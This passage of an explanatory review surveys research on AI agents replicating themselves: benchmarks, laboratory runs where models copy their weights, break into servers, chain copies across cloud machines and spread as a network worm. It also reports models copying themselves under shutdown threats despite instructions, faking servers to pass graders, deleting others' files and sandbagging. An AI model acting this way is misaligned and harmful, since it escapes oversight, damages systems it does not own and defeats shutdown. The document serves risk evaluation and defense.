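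In practice, copies that share a cloud account, a wallet or a model provider can all stop at once, so their failures aren't independent. Qu and colleagues therefore treat an agent that only covers its own costs as less advanced than one that can move between machines. The first stops when its host closes the server, however much money it has. R also tends to fall as the population grows, because copies compete for the same customers and attract more attention, so they earn less and survive for a shorter time.

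Companies that deploy agents can set limits that don't depend on estimating R. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping resources, the number of agents and total spending, and using only models below the capability threshold for replication. A cap of 20 agents stops growth at 20 even if another agent would be profitable. But a company can enforce the cap only on accounts and machines it controls. The framework therefore places rogue replication at the edge of what deploying organisations can handle. Once copies are running on many organisations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

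### Why small agents could spread first

The copies in these examples rent GPUs, but an agent that uses a hosted model doesn't have to. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that such agents will probably spread before any that carry their own weights. In the essay's example, a user tells an OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a cloud server, and the agent does so with the user's credentials while the user sleeps. The copy isn't a problem yet, since the user asked for it and can delete it. It becomes dangerous when nobody is paying attention or it is running somewhere the user can't reach.

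These agents are also cheaper to run. A rented GPU costs $48 a day in the earlier example, even when the copy has no work. Model companies usually charge by use, so an agent that works two hours a day might pay about $2 for the model, at the rate quoted for MiniMax M2.5, plus the rent of a small server. Some hosts offer basic servers for free. An agent could therefore keep running on an income far too small to rent a GPU.

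An agent can change by adding a line to its own text files, and its copies inherit the change. Copies that earn more or attract less attention would tend to leave more descendants, so over time selection could favour agents that spread better, even if nobody designed them for it. But the model they use limits how capable they can become, and many changes would make a copy worse at surviving.

The cloud host, the payment firm or the model company could cut these agents off, but the host has to notice an agent first, and from the outside it may look like any other small web application that calls a language model. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosts look for servers making frequent calls to model companies and check those for dangerous behaviour. Many ordinary businesses run servers like this, so the calls alone can't identify a rogue agent.

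Model companies are better placed to stop copies. When the essay appeared, only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long periods, so the few companies selling them could have stopped most copies by recognising and refusing their requests. This is a strong objection to the idea that the first small replicators would be uncontrollable. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses. It expects scams, spam and wasted computing rather than a catastrophe, and says copies could be simple to shut down in the easiest cases.

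The objection weakens as open-weight models improve. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and if one refuses to serve the agent, the others can still accept it. If they all refuse, the agent can still run the model on its own GPU, but then it has to pay the $48 a day.

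## Tests of single steps

A profitable agent still has to get a working copy onto the machine it rents. Evaluators have mostly tested the steps of this process separately. In a single-step test, the evaluator completes the earlier steps, such as opening a cloud account, and scores the agent only on the next one.

Testing each step separately is safer than letting an agent attempt the whole process on the internet, and the evaluator learns more about weak models. If ten models fail a test of the whole process, they all score zero, whether they got stuck at the start or near the end. Separate tests show where each model gets stuck.

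### What a pass or a failure shows

AISI built its replication benchmark, RepliBench, from component tasks. AISI reasons that a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do each of them could replicate. A developer can therefore use a model's failures as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

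Passing every step is weaker evidence, because the chances multiply, as in the earlier example of seven independent steps at 90% each. The result changes quickly with the success rate:

| Success at each step | Success at all seven |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% |

A model that improves from 80% to 95% on each step becomes more than three times as likely to complete the whole process. Someone who watches only the step scores could therefore underestimate how quickly models are becoming able to complete it.

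The result also depends on whether the same runs fail at different steps. Suppose an agent scores 90% on each of the seven steps. If the same tenth of its runs fail at every step, perhaps because the agent misread its instructions, it completes 90% of runs. If every failure falls in a different run, it completes only 30%.

Even 30% may be too high, because an agent can do worse at a step in sequence than in a separate test, where the evaluator provides a suitable machine and a valid login. In a real run, the agent starts from whatever it set up earlier, which may be a server with too little memory. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Laboratory runs of the whole process test for such mistakes directly.

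If the agent gets a second, independent try at each step, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and its chance of completing all seven steps rises to 93%. Some steps may allow only one try, however. A person who runs many agents may also need only one to succeed. If each has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 95%.

Failing a step is good evidence that an agent can't replicate only if the agent needs that step. An agent that can't earn money may still be able to replicate if a developer has given it a key to a well-funded account. Test results also depend on the harness. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, AISI found that the best harnesses built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024.

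A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model that reasoned about underperforming without being told to, but its monitors could have missed a model that didn't write down its intentions.

### What early models got wrong

For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, METR gave 12 tasks to each of four agents. METR was fairly confident that any agent able to replicate in the real world could do most or all of the tasks. Three of the agents used versions of GPT-4 and the other used Claude v1.3, so all the models were closed.

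The agents fully completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks: finding a password on a computer, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read news stories, and looking up an election figure.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) identifies three of METR's tasks as related to self-replication. The tasks were to set up a language model on a rented server, write a new agent, and make an agent restart automatically when its machine restarts. None of the four agents completed any of them.

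For the server task, METR supplied an AWS account and asked agents to get GPT-J, an early open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, running on a server. The most successful agent rented a large server and downloaded relevant code, but didn't get the model working. Another agent didn't save the key it needed to log in to its server.

On the restart task, the Claude agent guessed incorrectly where its own program was stored. It then tried to test its work by stopping the program. METR had put a stand-in for the program on the machine, but if the real one had been running there, the agent would have shut itself down.

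METR was testing ability rather than willingness, so when a model refused a task, a person replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would go ahead. METR concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate but warned that the next generation might not be far from it. Better harnesses, larger models or further training could help. The released version of GPT-4, for instance, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and harmless, not to replicate.

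Citing METR's work, Google tested its closed Gemini Pro and Ultra models for what it called "self-proliferation", using tasks that involved acquiring resources and self-improvement. According to *Gemini* (2023), the agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, another closed model, did no better. In one task, OpenAI gave it access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and asked it to load an open model and make that model available to other programs. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a 0% success rate on replication tasks over 100 trials. In most runs, GPT-4o completed smaller steps, such as creating login keys or connecting to the server.

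A few of those runs passed the automatic grader before people checked them. In one, GPT-4o had set up a server that accepted requests in the right format but had no language model behind it. Air and colleagues require a copy to answer requests, which guards against this kind of false success.

Zero successes in 100 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, if the trials were alike and independent.

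Newer closed models have overcome some of these obstacles. In Air and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes got a new model running and answering requests on another machine. The job has also become easier because customers can now rent a GPU server with an open model already running.

Companies' main safety ratings give only indirect evidence about replication. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed autonomous replication as a "research category", meaning it could pose severe risks but did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the closed model "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" in biology and chemistry, and below "High" in AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity rating is relevant to breaking into computers rather than renting them.

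Google's framework had a similar focus by mid-2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests of the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro for risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, where a model hides its real aims. The model did not reach Google's critical levels in any of these areas. Skill at machine-learning research would probably help a model set up a copy of itself, but a research score doesn't measure whether it can do so.

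### The AI Security Institute's results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI identifies both as closed models but doesn't name them.

AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results. The rise is too large to be noise, but the average doesn't show whether a model fails some tasks every time. A model would score 64% if it always passed seven of the 11 tasks and never passed the other four, or if it passed every task about 64% of the time. If replication requires even one of the four failed tasks, the first model can't complete the process however often it tries, while the second might with enough attempts.

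In the third quarter of 2025, AISI compared five leading models on four parts of replication. These were the best scores:

| Part of replication | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining compute | 84% |
| Replicating onto compute | 46% |
| Persisting there | 70% |

AISI identifies the five models only as A to E, so the table can't be split into open and closed models. The models were better at getting a machine than at putting a working copy on it. GPT-4o had the same weakness a year earlier, when it could log in to a server but not get a model running there.

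AISI also counts persistence among the steps that models struggle with, although the best score of 70% compares fairly well with the best scores on other steps. That score is the highest of five models, and some of the others may have done much worse.

If one model had these four scores as its chances of completing four independent steps, it would complete them all about 22% of the time:

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22

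Without retries, an agent with the best score on each of the four steps could complete all of them at most 46% of the time, the rate for its weakest step. This is only an illustration, because the four best scores may belong to different models and each is an average over several tasks.

The Trends Report gives no separate score for RepliBench's identity-check tasks, so the 84% for obtaining compute doesn't measure how often models pass identity checks. In 2023, METR's agents often failed to open ordinary web accounts, and a security check deterred one from signing up with a web host.

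Today's best closed models would probably score higher than those AISI tested in 2025. No post listed on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces newer replication results, but in May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Cyber tasks test different skills, so this trend is only indirect evidence that replication scores have risen.

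### What simulated services leave out

RepliBench runs in a closed test environment, where AISI uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers when it can. A simulated provider follows rules that the evaluator wrote, while a real one may also have fraud detection, staff who review unusual accounts and other customers who want the same GPUs. A real provider can decline a card, give a new account a low quota or have no suitable machine left.

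The passage of time is especially hard to simulate. A real provider may accept an agent's payment on Monday and close the account on Friday. In a short test of persistence, the agent only has to survive the faults and shutdowns that the evaluator included, and it loses no real money if it rents the wrong machine or forgets to delete one.

AISI says its results may not carry over to the real world because of delays, costs and the difficulty of making different systems work together. In December 2025 it judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

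But some tests may be harder than the real task. A simulated cloud may lack the documentation search, detailed error messages and agent tools that cloud companies now offer. AISI also warns that its tests may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't train them further, doesn't use as much computing power as possible at test time and doesn't always build a custom harness. In later work on agents, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how difficult a task the agents could solve.

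Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model can satisfy a grader without doing the work, the evaluator may record a false success. For example, an agent might pass an automatic check by setting up a fake model server, but it would still have no working copy of itself.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate or would try to do so unprompted. When the Trends Report came out, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting self-replication or sandbagging.

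### How far behind open-weight models are

The models that scored over 60% on RepliBench were closed. One can roughly estimate open-weight models' scores from how far they trail closed models on other tests.

In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The gap was about four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning, and up to eight months on METR's tests of how long a task models can complete. AISI suggests that open models may be worse at long tasks, or that their developers may put more effort into scoring well on popular benchmarks.

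Replication is a long task, so eight months is probably the better estimate of the gap between closed and open models. Two closed models had passed 60% on RepliBench by the second quarter of 2025. If the same gap applied, open models would have reached that level by early 2026.

The gap has since narrowed on some tests. In mid-2026, AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

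*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a gap of about three to six months on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench is more relevant here because its tasks involve typing commands on a computer, as an agent would do to set up a rented server. But a good score on it doesn't show that a model can pay for the server or keep the account open.

These gaps are for the strongest open-weight models, which tend to be much larger than the 27-billion-parameter model used in the earlier calculations and so need more GPUs. Results for smaller models are mixed. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a test of one step, in which models had to write a program that copies itself. A program counted as viable only if it produced a working "grandchild", a copy made by its copy.

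| Models tested | Number that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 9 flagship models, open and closed | 5 |
| 7 open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters | 2 |
| 18 models with up to 30 billion parameters, run locally at 4 bits | 0 |

The flagship result can't be broken down by open and closed models. One provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, and another model, Inkling, was unavailable, so neither case shows a lack of ability.

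The two smaller models that succeeded were Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The newer Qwen3.8 27B failed, so success may depend partly on luck or on how well a model happens to suit the task. *Self-Replicating Language Models* concludes that models small enough to run locally can't yet write what they need to replicate themselves.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of quantisation. All 18 local models ran at 4 bits, which loses some accuracy, while the experimenters used the two successful models through an online service. One of those two, Qwen3.6 27B, is small enough to run on one rented GPU. Its success shows that a model of this size can write a self-copying program, but the test didn't require it to rent a machine for the copy.

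## Laboratory runs of the whole process

In a whole-process test, an agent starts on one machine and has to produce a working copy of itself on another in a single run. Researchers have published several such tests since December 2024, and open-weight models have passed some of them. The tests differ most in how the agent gets the second machine. The researchers provide it in the earlier tests and the agent has to break into it in the later ones, but the agent does not rent it in any of them.

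### Copying to a machine the researchers provide

The first results came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They put each model in a simple harness that let it run commands, told it to replicate itself on the local device and left it alone. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second model server and a second agent program that could keep running without the original.

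The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 24% to 76% for Llama and about 60% to 98% for Qwen, so Qwen may not be much better at this task.

In these trials the copy ran on the same computer as the original, an isolated machine with eight GPUs. The agent started in a folder that already held its weights and harness. It didn't have to find a machine, log in to one or send files over a network, so the 50% and 90% rates apply to an easier task than copying to another machine. The researchers had earlier seen an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network, but they don't report how many attempts this took.

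Some agents failed even at that. In three trials, the Llama agent never worked out how to make a copy. For example, it overlooked that a copy needs its own model server, or it started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model, much as GPT-4o did in one of OpenAI's tests. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model server in case it was blocking the new one, and this ended the run.

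The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models on a harder version of the task. The second machine was now a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The agent had to log in to a mock cloud service to get the container, then transfer its files, install the necessary software, and start the model server and the harness. The researchers left some of the software off the installation list so that the agent would have to notice what was missing.

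Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, about a quarter of its size, each succeeded in seven. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. General ability seems to have mattered, because the successful models all scored above 39 on LiveBench, a benchmark that covers mathematics, coding, language and reasoning.

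The mock login was much easier than opening an account with a cloud provider. The prompt contained the customer ID and password, and the service supplied a machine to any agent that entered them. The researchers acknowledge that they provided the computing resources, and they treat acquiring them as a separate capability. They argue that an agent may already have access to other machines, because its user wants help managing servers or because it found login details in a file. This is a fair point about agents that hold a developer's API key, but the experiment still begins after the money and account steps.

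The follow-up also describes a few single runs with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In one, the agent read that its operators were about to shut it down permanently and replace it with a new version. It had been told to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. The researchers present this as copying without explicit instructions, but asking an agent to keep a system running through a shutdown is close to asking for a copy, and one run doesn't show how often this would happen.

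In another run, the second machine had too little disk space, so the agent deleted files that were already there. On somebody else's server, deleting files could do damage before the copy started.

### The Fudan results and METR's definition

Pan and colleagues concluded that the two models had crossed a "red line", but the models did not meet METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation. That definition requires an agent to make money, get more computing power, install itself on new systems, improve itself, and change its strategy when one fails. The Fudan agents installed themselves and often recovered from errors, but they didn't earn or buy anything, and they copied themselves without making improvements.

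The researchers deliberately chose a narrower definition, so this objection applies less to their experiment than to the conclusions people might draw from it. Of the seven steps, the first study tests whether an agent can start the model. The follow-up adds transferring the weights and a simulated form of provisioning. Pan and colleagues also report cases relevant to the last step, in which an agent made a copy and told it to make another, but they give no success rate.

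METR's and OpenAI's agents had failed at similar tasks, though the work was arguably basic, since the Fudan group's agent only had to copy files, start programs and read error messages. The group attributes the earlier failures to evaluators not getting the most out of their models, partly because of their harnesses. It published its own harness so that others could check.

A difference between the tasks may explain as much. The Fudan agents could examine a working installation of themselves, which in the follow-up included scripts for starting the model server. METR's agents had to set up an unfamiliar model on a new server. The Fudan results are good evidence that open-weight models could duplicate a working installation by late 2024, but they don't show that these models were better than GPT-4o at setting up a rented server from scratch.

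### Copying under operational pressure

The Fudan agents were mostly following an instruction to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether agents would copy themselves when nobody mentioned copying but the situation gave them a reason to. The study covered 15 open-weight and 6 closed models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately.

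The agents ran on a Kubernetes cluster at a commercial cloud provider. Kubernetes is software that manages programs across a group of servers, called a cluster. An operator sets how many copies of a program should run, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies to match. Each agent was a program on the cluster and had permission to change these settings.

In one scenario, the agent's service became overloaded and the agent had to bring it back to normal. In the other, an automatic process kept reducing the number of running copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. The researchers intended the agent to solve the second problem by setting up a separate group of copies that the process would not affect. Each model had ten trials in each scenario.

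Eighteen of the 21 models made at least one copy in each scenario. The researchers were more interested in copies beyond what the task required, which 14 models made in at least one overload trial and 11 made in at least one shutdown trial.

The same model could behave very differently in the two scenarios:

| Model | Trials with too many copies: overload | Trials with too many copies: shutdown |
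|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 would have seemed safe if judged only on the overload results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which summarises the experiment, notes that capability alone did not determine the risk, because models of similar ability behaved very differently.

These results are weak evidence that models want to survive. Adding copies is the normal way to fix an overloaded service, and an agent that can't tell whether the new copies are working may add more. In the shutdown scenario, the prompt told the agent to keep its service continuously available, so an agent that made copies was following its instructions, even if it did so wastefully.

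In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues repeated the overload scenario with four models but told them not to use any of the cluster's resources, so making copies meant disobeying an instruction. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 2 of 10 trials, down from 9, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying entirely. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made copies in 9 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all 10. The paper's text describes the Claude models as having stopped, but its table contradicts this for Claude Sonnet 4.

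The researchers then added a threat to shut down and replace any agent that failed. With the threat, o4-mini made copies in 3 of 10 trials, up from 2, and made too many in 2 trials, up from none. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. But differences this small could easily be chance, and none of the other three models made copies more often under the threat.

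In the overload scenario, a model needed to make only one request to copy itself, and Kubernetes handled the remaining steps. A closed model's copy contained only the harness and settings, and kept using the model company's servers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when models decide to make copies than of whether they could set one up on an empty machine.

### Breaking into the second machine

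Air and colleagues at Palisade Research did not give their agents ready access to the second machine, so the agents had to break into it before they could copy anything to it. In the main experiments, the agent and its target ran in separate containers on one GPU server. The target hosted a website with a planted security weakness.

The success rate depends on whether one counts the runs in which the model refused:

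| Model | Working copies | Runs without refusal | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 (33%) | 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 47 (19%) | 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 31 (13%) | 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 25 (0%) | 26 (0%) |

The percentages in brackets give working copies as a share of those runs. The third column is the better measure of capability. The fourth shows the results when the researchers asked the published models to replicate.

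Refusals also varied between experiments. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs against this target, none of 114 against a second target and 327 of 421 in a third set. Refusals that vary this much are hard to rely on as a safeguard, even when no one has tried to remove them.

### Where the runs failed

For the open-weight models, Air and colleagues divided the work between two agents. One broke in and then had to start a second agent, which did the copying. The table shows how many runs reached each milestone, leaving out refusals:

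| Milestone | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 47 | 48 |
| Found the website | 45 | 48 |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 28 |
| Gained full control of the target | 30 | 28 |
| Second agent started work | 15 | 27 |
| Found the model files | 12 | 27 |
| Put the weights on the target | 9 | 27 |
| Started the model server | 9 | 16 |
| Copy answered requests | 9 | 16 |

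The larger model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the model files in only 26%. Most of that drop happened at the handover, because the second agent never started work in half of the successful break-ins. Every run in which the weights reached the target ended with a working copy.

The smaller model showed almost the opposite pattern. It obtained login details less often, but after a successful break-in it nearly always transferred the weights. It then failed to start the model server in 11 of 27 runs. So open-weight models do not all fail at the same step. The two models also used different harnesses, which may explain some of the difference.

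The larger model completed the whole process in only 19% of its runs, although at every milestone except the handover, at least 75% of the runs that got that far succeeded.

Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that took too long or to the agent running out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They distinguish these problems from limits on the models' capability. A better harness or a longer time limit might fix them, but an agent working alone would have to use the harness it had.

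An agent that rents a server has full control of it from the start, so the most relevant success rates are those measured from the point of full control. From that point, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9 of 30 runs (30%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 (57%). These rates are only a rough guide to success on a rented server. The experiment moved the weights between two containers on the same physical machine, while a renting agent would have to send or download them over the internet. On the other hand, the agent could choose a server with common AI software already installed.

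### What the closed models copied

Air and colleagues gave the same job to six closed models, but had them install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which were on the starting machine, instead of their own.

| Model | Released | Working copies | Runs without refusal | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 | 36 (6%) | 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 37 (16%) | 43 (14%) |
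| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 | 36 (81%) | 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 | 47 (0%) | 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 | 85 (0%) | 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 | 36 (33%) | 82 (15%) |

Success rates have risen very fast within each model family. Claude's rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, mostly because it got better at the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but got the weights onto it in only 8. Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped replication from the capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

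Claude Opus 4.6 makes only the first copy, because that copy runs on Qwen. If Claude succeeds 81% of the time and the Qwen copy succeeds 19% of the time against a similar target, the chance of a second-generation copy is about 15% (0.81 × 0.19).

Air and colleagues use the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will soon be able to do, and they point out that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4 at 33%. The match is approximate because there were so few runs. The 95% intervals are about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and 22% to 47% for Qwen. There is better evidence for the general trend. For instance, Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in a simplified setting.

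### A chain of three copies

To test whether a copy could make another, Air and colleagues saved the machine that an agent had set up and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs at the second stage (9%) and 6 of 94 at the third (6%). With one attempt at each stage, the chance of completing all three would be about 0.1%:

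0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

This understates how often a persistent agent would succeed, because a real agent could retry after a failure. But it suggests that long chains would be rare with this model unless something retried the failed stages.

In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, the more successful model, copied itself across four cloud machines in different countries. The researchers started it once, on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the original prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened. The researchers then ended the experiment, with the last copy still working.

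This shows that a 27-billion-parameter model can copy itself repeatedly over the internet, but Air and colleagues report no success rate for chains across separate cloud machines. If each hop independently had the 33% success rate of the main experiment, three hops in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

Air and colleagues also helped the agents find each target by setting up every machine so that the same name led to the next target. An agent on the open internet would have to search for a suitable machine, which the researchers did not test.

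### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested whether copies could spread through a whole network. They built an isolated imitation of a company network from 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. They released their worm from one attacking machine, let it run for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The researchers did not train the model further. They believed the harness made up for the knowledge a small model lacks.

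| Result | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| A copy of the worm was running | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure counts only the 31.3 machines with a correctly identified weakness, of which the worm went on to control 23.1.

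Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most failures came from faulty code, even though the worm had chosen a suitable approach. It reached so many machines because other copies tried again. If attempts were independent, three at 44% each would succeed at least once 82% of the time, but some machines were much harder than others, and repeated attempts helped less on those.

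The number of machines with copies rose at a roughly constant pace at first, rather than exponentially, and then slowed as the easy targets ran out. The copies took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

### How machines with GPUs served the others

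Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, and by design they answer queries from the copies on the other 28. If one GPU machine is overloaded or goes offline, its queries go to another. A cheap device with almost no computing power can therefore host a copy that attacks other machines, as long as it can reach a GPU.

The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their experiments, so in the main runs the 5 machines had no GPUs of their own, and every copy of the worm sent its queries to a shared pool of the researchers' GPUs. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore counts copies of the worm's software, and isn't evidence that the worm ever set up a model server in those runs.

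Guan and colleagues tested that part separately on machines with real GPUs. The worm copied itself, started the model and launched the new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single GPU. They don't think the pool increased the number of machines the worm reached, because copies can always fall back on an earlier model server. In a real network, that fallback would work only while at least one of those servers was running.

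A copy without a GPU can't plan an attack if every model server it knows is gone. In a network like this one, defenders might therefore be able to disable the other copies for a while by first cleaning the few GPU machines, along with the attacker's own. Cleaning them would not help if the copies could send their queries to a GPU outside the network. Guan and colleagues, by contrast, write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop the worm.

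### How much the laboratory conditions matter

The planted weaknesses seriously limit what these experiments show about breaking in. Air and colleagues' targets each had one simple weakness and no protective layers, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The security expert O'Reilly makes the same point about the planted weaknesses in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly adds that malware has copied itself for decades and that, to O'Reilly's knowledge, nobody has yet done it in the wild with local language models.

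Guan and colleagues used more realistic targets, with documented flaws and common mistakes from real networks. Three extra machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. With access to published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. But every machine on the network had at least one exploitable weakness and could reach every other machine. A well-maintained company network would have fewer exploitable weaknesses and more barriers, though this would not affect an agent that rents its servers.

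Most of the experiments instructed the AI to copy itself, so they are a poor guide to whether it would do so without being told. Only Zhang and colleagues and a single run in the Fudan follow-up tried to test that. The instructions matter much less for deliberate misuse. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* are more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI running wild by itself.

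No one defended against the agents in any of these experiments. Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus software or active firewall, and Air and colleagues' targets had no intrusion detection. The two groups differ on how much time defenders would have. Air and colleagues compare their 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. Guan and colleagues note that their worm, which took five days to reach half the network, gives defenders more time than a conventional worm.

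The five-day figure is probably the better guide to a varied network, because Air and colleagues' agents each had one easy target at a known address. But even five days is less than ten. Guan and colleagues' worm should be easier to notice than a careful human intruder because they gave it no way to hide, though a future attacker might build one that can.

A large file transfer and a suddenly busy GPU are warning signs that an intruder is running a model on an office network, because the machines there normally do other work. Both are ordinary on a rented GPU server, as Air and colleagues point out about AI infrastructure in general. A provider would have to look at the customer's account, payments or behaviour to find a replicating agent.

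### Who supplied the machines

In every experiment the researchers obtained the computers before the agent started:

| Experiment | Machines | How the agent got access |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, counted trials | The researchers' own server | It was already running there |
| Fudan follow-up | A container on the researchers' server | It logged in with details from the prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | A cluster at a commercial cloud provider | The researchers gave it permission |
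| Air and colleagues, four-machine chain | Servers from several cloud providers | It broke in |
| Guan and colleagues | Virtual machines and a pool of GPUs in the laboratory | It broke in |

The four-machine chain ran on commercial cloud servers, so it is the easiest of these experiments to misread as evidence that a model can rent its own. Air and colleagues had rented the servers from three companies, and the model never opened an account, passed an identity check, chose a server or paid for one. As far as the companies could tell, their customer was a paying research group.

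Running all four servers for 2 hours and 41 minutes would cost about $15 to $27, which an agent with a well-funded account could easily afford. Air and colleagues put the price of the type of GPU in three of the servers at $1 to $2 an hour. The fourth server has one GPU of a faster type, and their estimate for a pair of these implies a price of $2.50 to $4 an hour for one.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to renting computers by program. Their agents already had permission to start more copies on a commercial cloud and did so with ordinary management requests, much as an agent with a developer's API key could. But the researchers had already set up the cluster and its software, so the agents only had to request more copies.

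## Setting up a model on unfamiliar devices

The four servers in Air and colleagues' chain all had data-centre GPUs. In a study published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested how far models can get on cheaper and more varied hardware. They conclude that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across internet-of-things devices, which are everyday products with a small computer and a network connection, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

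They ran several experiments, none of which covers the whole process on real devices:

| Experiment | What did the setting up | Model installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
| 9 types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on 8 types |
| 8 emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |

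### One model on fifteen TV boxes

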